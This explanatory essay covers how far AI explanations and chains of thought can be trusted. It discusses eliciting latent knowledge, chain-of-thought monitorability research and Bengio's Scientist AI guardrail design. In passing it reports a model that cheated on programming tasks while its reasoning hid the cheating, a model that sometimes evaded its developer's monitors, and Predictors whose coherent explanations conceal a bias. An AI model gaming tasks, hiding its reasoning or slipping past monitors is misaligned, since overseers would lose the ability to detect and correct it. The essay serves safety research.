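A doctor who finds no warning in an AI system's explanation may infer that the system has noticed nothing wrong. In 2021, Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, published a report on why this inference can fail and why the problem is hard to fix. They called the problem eliciting latent knowledge, meaning information that a system has but doesn't report. ARC sees the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

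The standard example is a system that guards a diamond. One part of it predicts what a camera in the room will show. To do this well, it has to represent what is happening in the room, in some internal form that people can't read. A second part, the reporter, has access to that internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on simple situations where they know the answer.

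At least two very different reporters would get every training question right:

- The direct translator finds what the first part has represented about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the camera image and gives that answer. As *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes it, this reporter translates only the observations, then fills in the rest by reasoning as a human would.

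Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the picture shows the diamond in its usual place. The first part may have predicted this picture because it represents the hack. The direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe, because a person who saw the picture would think so.

More training of the same kind doesn't separate the two reporters. They disagree only in situations that fool people, and people can't supply the right answers for those. A test of 3,000 questions would show no disagreement, but the resulting bound would apply only to questions people can already answer.

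One strategy in ARC's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which someone has stolen it. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both because it uses only the picture, so developers could penalize it by rewarding reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could earn that reward without answering truthfully, by responding to some hidden difference between the worlds that has nothing to do with the diamond.

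The researcher could also train a probe, but its training would have the same gap. She has to label examples before the probe can learn to detect "stolen", and she can label only the thefts she knows about. Asking the model more insistently doesn't help much either. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* notes that the most common approach is some variation on asking the model what it thinks, which is how the problem arises.

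The human simulator's explanation would satisfy most guards, because a clear picture from a working camera is good evidence. But strictly, it fails both the justificatory and causal standards, because it leaves out the hack, which the system has represented and which would reverse the verdict. The guard can't discover this omission from the explanation, so he needs the explanation to be complete unless he has another source of evidence, such as walking into the room and looking.

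The completeness argument requires the highest grade of causal faithfulness in the table, but even an explanation that meets this standard may leave out information the doctors want. A faithful explanation of an output covers what the system used to produce it, which can be less than all the information the system has. Suppose the dosing system can infer from a patient's records that she is probably allergic to a different drug. The allergy doesn't affect the dose, so a complete explanation of the dose would omit it, but the doctor would still want to know about it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose their own solution to this problem of latent knowledge as part of a design called Scientist AI.

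### Does monitoring a chain of thought need faithfulness?

Many developers now check their AI systems' chains of thought for signs of trouble, either by reading them or by having another model read them. Researchers disagree about how causally faithful the chains of thought must be for this to work.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI systems that reason in human language offer a rare opportunity, because people can monitor their reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave. Their many co-authors include Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. They concede that some misbehavior will go unnoticed, and recommend using the method alongside others. They also warn that the opportunity may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

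Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behavior from a model's reasoning and actions. Unlike faithfulness, it depends on the monitor and on what the monitor is meant to detect. For example, a chain of thought could misdescribe how a model does arithmetic and still reveal every plan to cheat.

A monitor can also be useful in two ways, which place very different demands on the chain of thought. If the chain contains a plan to cheat, the monitor raises an alarm and somebody investigates. This works even if the chain is a poor account of the computation, since the investigation will show whether the model cheated. If the chain contains nothing suspicious and people conclude that the model behaved well because the monitor raised no alarm, they are applying the argument from no hidden aim, or from completeness, to a chain of thought.

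Silence can be good evidence without a faithful chain, provided somebody has measured how often the monitor misses things. Suppose a model cheats on 1% of tasks, and the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of those cases and in 5% of honest ones. When there is no alarm, the probability that the model cheated is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.20}{0.01 \times 0.20 + 0.99 \times 0.95} \approx 0.2\%$$

So silence reduces the probability from 1% to 0.2%. This calculation doesn't depend on any facts about the model's internal computation. But the 80% detection rate comes from a test, and it holds only for misbehavior like the test examples. The extrapolation argument therefore applies here too, with detection rates in place of disagreement rates.

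Some researchers therefore think monitorability is what matters. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) attribute this view, for monitoring a model as it runs, to Emmons and colleagues. Emmons and colleagues distinguish a chain of thought that rationalizes an answer from one that does part of the computation. When a task is too hard for the model to solve without writing, its working has to appear in the text in some form. According to Li and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues treat tests of faithfulness as a proxy for monitorability.

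### The case for separate evidence

In their November 2026 position paper, Li and colleagues argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa, and they support this with two experiments.

In the first, DeepSeek-14B, a model with public weights, looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Li and colleagues trained a probe to detect when the model was identifying a vulnerability, then removed that pattern from the network's activations. This changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random patterns changed it in between 5 and 11. The result is some evidence, though not strong, that the stated step influenced the answer, and they don't present it as proof that the reasoning was faithful.

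Li and colleagues then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the chain of thought, the model's answer and a reference answer, and asked the jurors to grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Their grades matched the human grade 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched it 53% of the time. Across three models they tested, the jury identified only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one that the jury accepted, DeepSeek-14B claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory. The program had no such flaw, because all the functions involved stop at the same null character.

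This experiment supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Li and colleagues draw. The jury's task, like the pharmacist's, was to judge whether an analysis was right, so its failure was a failure to check justifications. A monitor that looks for an intention to misbehave has a different task and might do better. The general point still holds, because even a perfectly faithful report of a bad argument can mislead a reader.

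In the second experiment, the researchers added a false hint that an expert favored a wrong answer. A monitor then had to separate 11 cases in which the model had switched to that answer from 11 in which it hadn't, and got all 22 right. But the monitor had been given the correct answers, and a rule based only on the model's final answer did equally well, so we can't learn anything about the chain of thought from the monitor's success. Seven attempts to find a compact place in the network where the hint took effect all failed. The hint's influence may be spread through the network, or the methods may be too weak to locate it.

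In this case the monitor succeeded, but the faithfulness of the chain of thought remains unverified. That is a weaker result than a monitor succeeding with a chain known to be unfaithful. Li and colleagues are careful to distinguish the two, and they propose that anyone making a claim about a chain of thought should state which property they mean, what they examined, and which links in the argument they tested and which they assumed. If a university used DeepSeek-14B as a tutor, Li and colleagues' second experiment would support using the monitor to flag swayed answers in similar cases, but not showing students the chain of thought as an account of how the tutor reached its answer.

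A related paper separates the two properties from the other direction, by training for one of them. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, start from the observation that ordinary training shapes a chain of thought to help produce a good answer, and nothing requires it to keep the information a monitor would want. Their method has the model write several chains of thought and answers for the same prompt. It then rewards each chain for making its own answer more probable than the chains do on average:

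$$\log \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, its own chain})}{\text{average over all chains of } P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt, chain})}$$

divided by the length of the answer. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.3 on average, the fraction is 3. A penalty discourages the model from changing what follows a given chain, so that it can't easily improve its score by giving old words a private meaning.

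They tried this on a small model that often cheated on programming tasks, while its chain of thought almost never revealed the cheating:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Answers that really solved the task | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| False alarms on other answers | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Before this training, the lack of an alarm from the monitor was useless as evidence that the model had not cheated. If a model cheats on 1% of tasks, the probability that it cheated when there was no alarm is still 1% under the monitor's earlier error rates. Under the error rates measured after training, that probability falls to about 0.65%, which is an improvement but not much assurance.

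The reward is for information about the answer, so a chain of thought that simply announced the answer in advance would score well without explaining anything about the process that produced it. Anwar and colleagues also distinguish between revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its chain becomes more open, and replacement, in which both its reasoning and its behavior change. Either change is welcome for safety, but neither shows that the chain completely describes the computation.

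### OpenAI's statements about Astra and safety cases

OpenAI has relied on this kind of monitoring more publicly than most developers. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* described reading the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs, but warned that this might not last.

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable widely available model at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could sometimes escape the company's monitors. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quoted the model's technical documentation, which called the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI said these findings came largely from tests in which researchers had told the model to avoid detection.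 It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol.

These two findings are hard to interpret together because, if the monitors behind those flags read the chain of thought, fewer flags could mean better behavior or less visible reasoning. For example, if the monitors' detection rate fell from 80% to 40%, a model that misbehaved as often as its predecessor would receive half as many flags. OpenAI's other tests found Astra better at staying within its authorized scope, which suggests that its behavior did improve. The company concluded that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

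Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent than about Astra itself. Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that can pass information through the same layers repeatedly before producing the next piece of text. The experts feared that other companies would take this further, until models reasoned in a form that people couldn't read at all. That change would also weaken Emmons and colleagues' point about hard tasks, because a model that can do more of the work internally has less need to write it down.

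On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI would apply the idea earlier, during training, but calls it an aspiration and doubts that the results can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

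OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. As proxies for it, the researchers studied how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second. The researchers call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

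A safety case can survive the loss of one safeguard if it doesn't depend on that safeguard alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes several layers of protection, including training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring them in most of the settings in which employees or outside users work with them. Extra layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought may both miss reasoning that the text leaves out, but a barrier that keeps the model off the internet works regardless of what the text contains.

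Outsiders will examine part of this argument. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about whether models could covertly work against their developers. The last is that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. This is the completeness argument restricted to one subject, since a chain of thought may omit a professor's hint or the real method of addition as long as it includes any plan to subvert the developers' safeguards. To measure how often such plans are omitted, Apollo needs examples of them, but those that researchers produce on request may not resemble the ones a model would form by itself.

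## What the Scientist AI proposal needs from its stated theories

Apollo tests whether people could detect a model's plan to work against its developers. The Scientist AI proposal is to build a system that would never form such a plan, because it would have no preferences about what happens in the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the project and founded the nonprofit LawZero to carry it out.

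Scientist AI would state theories about the world and give probabilities based on them. Its designers offer several arguments that it would be safe. One requires the theories to be good grounds for the probabilities, another requires the theories to have produced the probabilities, and the most mathematical argument doesn't depend on the theories.

### A Predictor and an Explainer

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two parts. The world model generates causal theories that explain the available data, and the inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Each answer is an average over all the theories, weighted by how well each one fits the data and how short it is. If two theories fit equally well and only one predicts that an action will do harm, a system that picked one of them could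 miss the danger, but the average still gives harm some probability.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the proposal, with different names and some different details. A neural network called the Predictor takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$, and returns $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the probability that $y$ is true. A second model, the Explainer, suggests other statements that could help explain the answer. Training pushes the Predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and a fixed body of data by the rules of probability. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if it estimates this posterior and the effects of its answers don't influence what it answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little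 data.

Two features of the training are meant to keep goals out of the Predictor. The first is contextualization, which labels every record in the training data either as a fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or as something someone said. If the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is accelerating upward, the data record only that the society made this claim in 2025. The Explainer must then include "the Earth is accelerating upward" among the possible explanations for the claim, so the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. Users later phrase their questions in the form reserved for facts, so the answer should be the Predictor's own estimate rather than what people would say.

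The second feature is consequence invariance, which means that training must not reward a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning from real-world results, but the Predictor may still learn to forecast those results, including the effects of its own answers.

A surrounding program, the scaffold, controls how the answers are used. Before it releases an answer or lets another AI system act, it can get the Predictor's estimate of how likely harm would be, and block the answer or action if the risk is too high. Bengio and his colleagues hope to use this guardrail on AI agents that people don't fully trust.

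### Two routes to an answer

The Predictor can estimate a probability directly, with a quick run of the network. Alternatively, the Explainer can propose some hypotheses, and the system can average the Predictor's answers over them. It draws $K$ samples, each of which marks the hypotheses as true or false according to how likely the Predictor thinks they are. If $z_k$ is the $k$-th sample, the average is

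$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z_k)$$

Suppose the hospital uses the system as a guardrail, and an AI agent proposes a dose for a patient. The Explainer suggests the hypothesis that her kidneys are failing. The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.3. It puts the probability of harm at 0.6 if her kidneys are failing and at 0.02 if they aren't. With many samples, the average comes to about

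$$0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.194$$

The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the log-odds of harm if an answer is released with the log-odds if it isn't. A simpler rule is enough here: block any action with a probability of harm above 0.1. The guardrail therefore blocks the dose. If the network had instead estimated the probability of harm directly as 0.03, the guardrail would have allowed the dose.

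The number of samples matters too. With ten, there is about a 15% chance that the hypothesis is true in at most one of them. The average would then be below 0.1, and the guardrail would allow the dose. With a hundred samples, this would almost never happen.

The two routes should give the same result, because the rules of probability require the overall chance of harm to equal the weighted average. A Predictor that gives 0.03 by one route and 0.194 by the other is inconsistent, and the training objective penalizes this. Suppose that, after more training, the direct estimate is also 0.194.

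The screen now shows the same number and hypothesis however the system arrived at the number. The hypothesis is an equally good reason to block the dose either way. But if the network estimated 0.194 directly and the Explainer supplied the hypothesis for display, the hypothesis justifies the number without having produced it.

We could tell the two routes apart by marking the hypothesis as false in every sample and changing nothing else. On the averaging route, the probability of harm would fall to 0.02 and the guardrail would allow the dose. On the direct route, the probability would stay at 0.194, just as the hospital's System B kept recommending 70 mg after we swapped its "over 65" state.

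Bengio and colleagues use $Q(y \mid x)$ for an answer from either route, and say that the system can return the Explainer's statements along with the probability. Using one symbol for both routes is fine for their theorem, but a doctor who reads those statements as an account of the computation needs to know which route the system took. Better training makes the route harder to identify from the answers, because the two routes' answers become more similar.

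### An Explainer that may mislead

LawZero's overview for general readers, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues), calls the Explainer a generator and the Predictor an estimator. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator can sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator evaluates them without bias. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the estimator to the verifier in a proof system and cite AI debate as a related idea.

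This argument needs only the justificatory standard. The Explainer might have suggested failing kidneys because of the patient's blood test, or because a rival drug company had tampered with the Explainer. If the Predictor's three probabilities are right, the case for blocking the dose is equally good either way.

However, the comparison with proof systems makes the Predictor seem easier to verify than it is. A person can read LEDA's short checkers and prove them correct, but the Predictor is a large neural network, and nobody can prove that its claims about kidneys are correct.

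The Explainer also chooses which hypotheses the Predictor considers. This choice would be harmless if the Predictor were perfectly consistent, because every hypothesis, even an irrelevant one, would then lead to the same average. For example, if rain in Montreal has no bearing on the dose, the probability of harm is 0.194 with or without rain.

A real Predictor will be inconsistent in places. Suppose the Explainer suggests the hypothesis that the patient's chart is up to date, and the Predictor gives this a probability of 0.9. It puts the probability of harm at 0.02 if the chart is up to date and 0.05 if it isn't. The average is 0.023, so the guardrail allows the dose, even though no hypothesis about her kidneys entered the calculation. An Explainer could exploit such inconsistencies by searching hundreds of hypotheses for the one with the lowest average.

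The proposed training rewards the Explainer for finding the statements most relevant to the question, not for searching in that way. The hospital could also run several sets of hypotheses and act on the highest average, but this would block more harmless doses.

So the Explainer doesn't have to be honest, but the Predictor has to be neutral and accurate. The Explainer's theories can't establish that by themselves, because the Predictor evaluates them. The designers have two further arguments about the Predictor, one based on how its answers depend on the theories and the other on how it was trained.

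### Predictions that pass through a stated theory

Fornasiere and colleagues write that predictions "must flow through an interpretable structure", a causal model whose variables have names in ordinary language. They argue that even if the estimator somehow acquired preferences, the system would still have to give explicit causal reasoning. They expect this to make goals harder to hide.

This argument needs the causal standard. If the probability of harm doesn't depend on the stated theory, a preference could affect that probability without changing the theory. The argument can therefore apply to the averaging route but not to the direct one. LawZero could make the guardrail use the averaging route for every decision, although that would be slower.

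Even on the averaging route, the explanation is faithful only to the last step. The system really does combine 0.3, 0.6 and 0.02 to get 0.194, but the network may have produced each of those three numbers directly. Suppose training has left the Predictor with a bias in favor of the drug's manufacturer, and it puts the probability of harm with failing kidneys at 0.2 instead of 0.6. The average is now

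$$0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.02 = 0.074$$

and the guardrail allows the dose. The hypothesis is still a sensible one and the arithmetic is correct. The bias affected one of the numbers that went into the average, much as the bet affected Claude's figure for the spots on one giraffe.

The hospital is still better off than if it had seen only the 0.074. A doctor can compare the 0.2 with the records of patients who took the drug while their kidneys were failing, and she may find that far more than a fifth of them were harmed. She would then have checked the justification and found an error, but she wouldn't know whether it came from a bias or from poor data.

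A user could also ask why the system assigns a hypothesis a probability of 0.2. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues said they wanted users to be able to query any part of an explanation more deeply. But each further explanation would introduce new hypotheses with their own probabilities, so the questions would have to stop at a probability that the network outputs without a reason.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 paper that the intuitive and "often more precise" answer to a particular question will generally remain uninterpretable. They compare the inference machine to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but in daily life relies on quick intuitions about it that she may be unable to put into words.

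This is a serious problem for the argument about hidden goals, which doesn't cover direct answers. If the direct answer is often more precise, users will have a reason to prefer it. The 2026 paper describes cases that favor the other route. For example, a sketch of a proof may allow more confidence in a conjecture than the network's first impression does. Which route is more accurate probably depends on the question, and only experiments can show how often each one is.

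### A bound on dangerous Predictors

The main theorem in the 2026 paper concerns how likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They count a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never releases a prediction. The theorem states that

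$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting all possible Predictors into bands according to their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous share of any band. If at most one in a billion Predictors in each band is dangerous before training, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

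The rarity of dangerous Predictors at the start of training would not be reassuring by itself, because accurate Predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, and training is supposed to find one. The bands address this by grouping Predictors with about the same loss, so a preference for low loss does little to favor one over another within a band.

The theorem needs neither standard of explanation. It classifies a Predictor by the likely effects of the answers that get past the guardrail, so a Predictor with excellent explanations can be dangerous and one with useless explanations can be safe. What the argument does need is a set of assumptions about harm and training:

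- The harm takes many coordinated errors, or very large ones. The argument doesn't cover harm from a single ordinary mistake.
- Dangerous Predictors are rare at every level of loss.
- Training doesn't concentrate on them. The theorem itself requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite, but if it were a billion in the example above, the bound would be 1 and would guarantee nothing.
- Nobody has chosen the starting beliefs or the data so that even ideal answers would lead to harm.

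Consequence invariance supports the third assumption without proving it. If training never measures the consequences of a Predictor's answers, it can favor dangerous Predictors only through accidental correlations with something it does measure.

The second assumption is harder to assess. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that severe harm to 100 users would require the Predictor to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of them, and that 1% of Predictors in a band make any given one of these mistakes. If the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be

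$$0.01^{10{,}000} = 10^{-20{,}000}$$

The paper adds that the theorem doesn't assume independence. That assumption would be a poor one, because the same weights produce all of a network's answers. A network that had learned to overlook one sign of distress might make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. If one Predictor in a thousand had this flaw, and the flaw were enough to cause the harm, at least one Predictor in a thousand would cause it. An appendix to the paper also accepts that harmful Predictors can be far more common if the harmful errors barely affect the loss.

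Nobody can calculate either factor directly. Researchers could refute the claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by finding many in a band, but failing to find any would not prove the claim. Bengio and colleagues call it a conjecture that they have not yet established for specific scenarios.

Readers who doubt the claim about training can rely instead on the simpler result that, with enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the ideal Predictor and becomes as safe to deploy as the ideal one. Both this result and the wider safety case assume that the ideal Predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. It would have to be safe over the whole period of use, because many small risks could each be acceptable and still add up to a large one.

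Both results also measure danger by the ideal Predictor's estimates, which reflect only what the data support. If nothing in the data suggests that grapefruit makes a drug toxic, a Predictor counts as safe even if its answers lead patients to take the two together. Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from such mistakes from the theorem's scope.

### The reply on latent knowledge

Scientist AI's two forms of statement are meant to keep it from answering like the human simulator in the diamond example. The guard can ask for the probability that the diamond is in the room, rather than the probability that somebody would say it is.

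In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), Bengio claimed only that, with enough data and computing power, people can trust the system when it is highly confident that a statement is true or false, though it may still withhold things it knows. Future harm is usually uncertain, so he would ask about its probability instead. Whether the ideal probability of harm is below 0.1 has a definite answer. If the system isn't confident either way, the guardrail should block the action. Withheld knowledge would then keep the hospital from giving a useful dose, but it wouldn't put a patient at risk.

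The guarantee describes a limit that no real system reaches. According to the 2026 paper, the Predictor may still be overconfident about some questions after any finite amount of training. Such questions should become rare among those people are expected to ask. But an AI agent looking for weaknesses in the guardrail would not ask the expected questions, and the paper leaves such attacks for future work.

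Bengio and colleagues also reply that the Explainer has to state which hypotheses it relies on, and that the Predictor gives each one a probability, which affects the answer. They argue that a rationale that looks plausible but doesn't support its conclusion would break the rules of probability, and that training would penalize it.

We can test this reply on four Predictors. Each outputs the hypothesis that the patient's kidneys are failing and assigns it a probability of 0.3. All four put the probability of harm at 0.02 if her kidneys are healthy.

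| What the Predictor does | Harm if her kidneys are failing | Average | Number it reports | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.194 | 0.03 | No |
| Computes the average | 0.6 | 0.194 | 0.194 | Yes |
| Gets the same number in another way | 0.6 | 0.194 | 0.194 | Yes |
| Favors the manufacturer | 0.2 | 0.074 | 0.074 | Yes |

The penalty for inconsistency excludes the first Predictor, whose explanation doesn't support its answer. It can't distinguish the second from the third, because their probabilities are identical. It also fails to exclude the fourth, whose stated reasons fit its answer perfectly but omit the preference that shaped both. A coherent explanation can therefore avoid the penalty even when something else helped cause the answer.

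The fourth Predictor does face a different penalty, because its answers are further from the ideal ones. Its figure of 0.2 has to be consistent with its answers about clinical trials of the drug, individual patients and how kidneys work. That would require the bias to spread into many other answers, some of which would conflict with the data. This is a real obstacle to a hidden goal, and probably the best part of the reply.

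However, this argument is about accuracy. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a goal-directed process in the network's weights could give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They reply that such a process must either show up in the explanations or sustain a coordinated pattern of errors, and they use the theorem to argue that such a pattern is unlikely. So for a coherent but biased Predictor, their reply depends on the bound and its assumptions.

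They also expect that if the system can put its latent knowledge into words, explanations that involve an agent will appear among the Explainer's suggestions, where people can audit them. This is plausible for the thief who hacks the camera, since he helps explain what is in the picture, but less plausible for the Predictor's own bias. The Explainer's job is to explain the patient's risk. The Predictor's bias toward a drug company doesn't affect her kidneys, so a complete theory of the patient would leave it out.

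Bengio and colleagues concede that they have only partly dealt with the problem of latent knowledge. The network might have beliefs it can't express as statements. They claim only that their safety guarantees don't require a full solution.

When an audience member asked which part of the program might prove hardest, Bengio also conceded that the meaning of the system's statements might drift from their ordinary meaning. He said he had arguments that this shouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. The 2026 paper gives one such argument. The same words have to account for measurements, translations, contradictions and claims from many sources, and a private meaning would usually fit this evidence less well than the ordinary one.

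Bengio suggested checking whether a statement's meaning has drifted by comparing how the system uses it with how an ordinary language model does. This could catch a large change. But an ordinary model learned its language from people, so the comparison may not help much in cases that fool people.

### Objections from outside the project

One critic objects that a system can't learn what causes what just by reading data, because it would have to act and see what changes. For example, a hospital's records might fit equally well with the theory that age makes a drug dangerous and the theory that weak kidneys do. If the system can't tell such theories apart, any causal theory it states with confidence will fail the justificatory standard.

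This is too strong as a general claim, because the training data would include other people's experiments. A trial that separated age from kidney function would be evidence about causes, whoever ran it. The order of events also helps, since causes come before their effects.

The objection has more force when nobody has run the right experiment. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the system would then average over the competing theories and have no drive to find out which is true. Averaging is honest but may not be very useful, and the critic expects laboratories whose systems can explore to stay ahead. The designers answer that people, or a separate program that the Predictor checks, can run the experiments.

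The same critic points out that a correct answer can be dangerous to follow. Asked how to cure cancer, the system might truthfully describe a plan that includes building a powerful AI agent. The explanation could meet both standards if the theory behind the plan were well supported and the system had used it to reach the answer. Better explanations wouldn't remove this danger, so the guardrail would have to detect that releasing the answer is risky.

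Bengio and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2025. A user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal and then carrying out the answers. Their remedy is again the guardrail, along with laws and other rules that restrict misuse.

Another audience member at Bengio's talk asked about attackers who plant false statements in the training data. Bengio answered that the system would record any doubtful statement as something a particular source had said. This protects the Predictor as long as the labels are right. If an attacker caused a false claim about a drug to be labeled as a measurement, the Predictor could treat it as evidence, and a faithful, consistent explanation might then rest on it. The 2026 paper says that its design doesn't rule out attacks on the labeling program.

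### What has been built and tested

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It lists requirements for contextualization but doesn't supply a program that meets them, and it presents its claims about language and meaning as assumptions for researchers to test in a working system.

Some of the underlying methods exist on a small scale. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues pointed to neural networks that generate causal theories roughly in proportion to their Bayesian probability. These networks were much smaller than leading AI models and handled short theories in narrow fields. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to show how the methods could scale up.

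In the short term, the 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model to propose ways a request might lead to harm. The full design would train a Predictor from scratch, because a model trained to continue human text may have picked up human goals. In their undated overview, Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales, but give no results.

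The 2026 paper suggests several tests for a working system. Researchers could ask about the same claim as a fact and as something somebody said, and see whether the answers differ when they should. They could also rephrase or translate a question and check whether the probability stays the same. These tests would show whether the Predictor interprets its statements correctly and uses them consistently. To find out whether its answers depend on the stated theories, researchers would also have to change the hypotheses and see whether the probabilities change accordingly.
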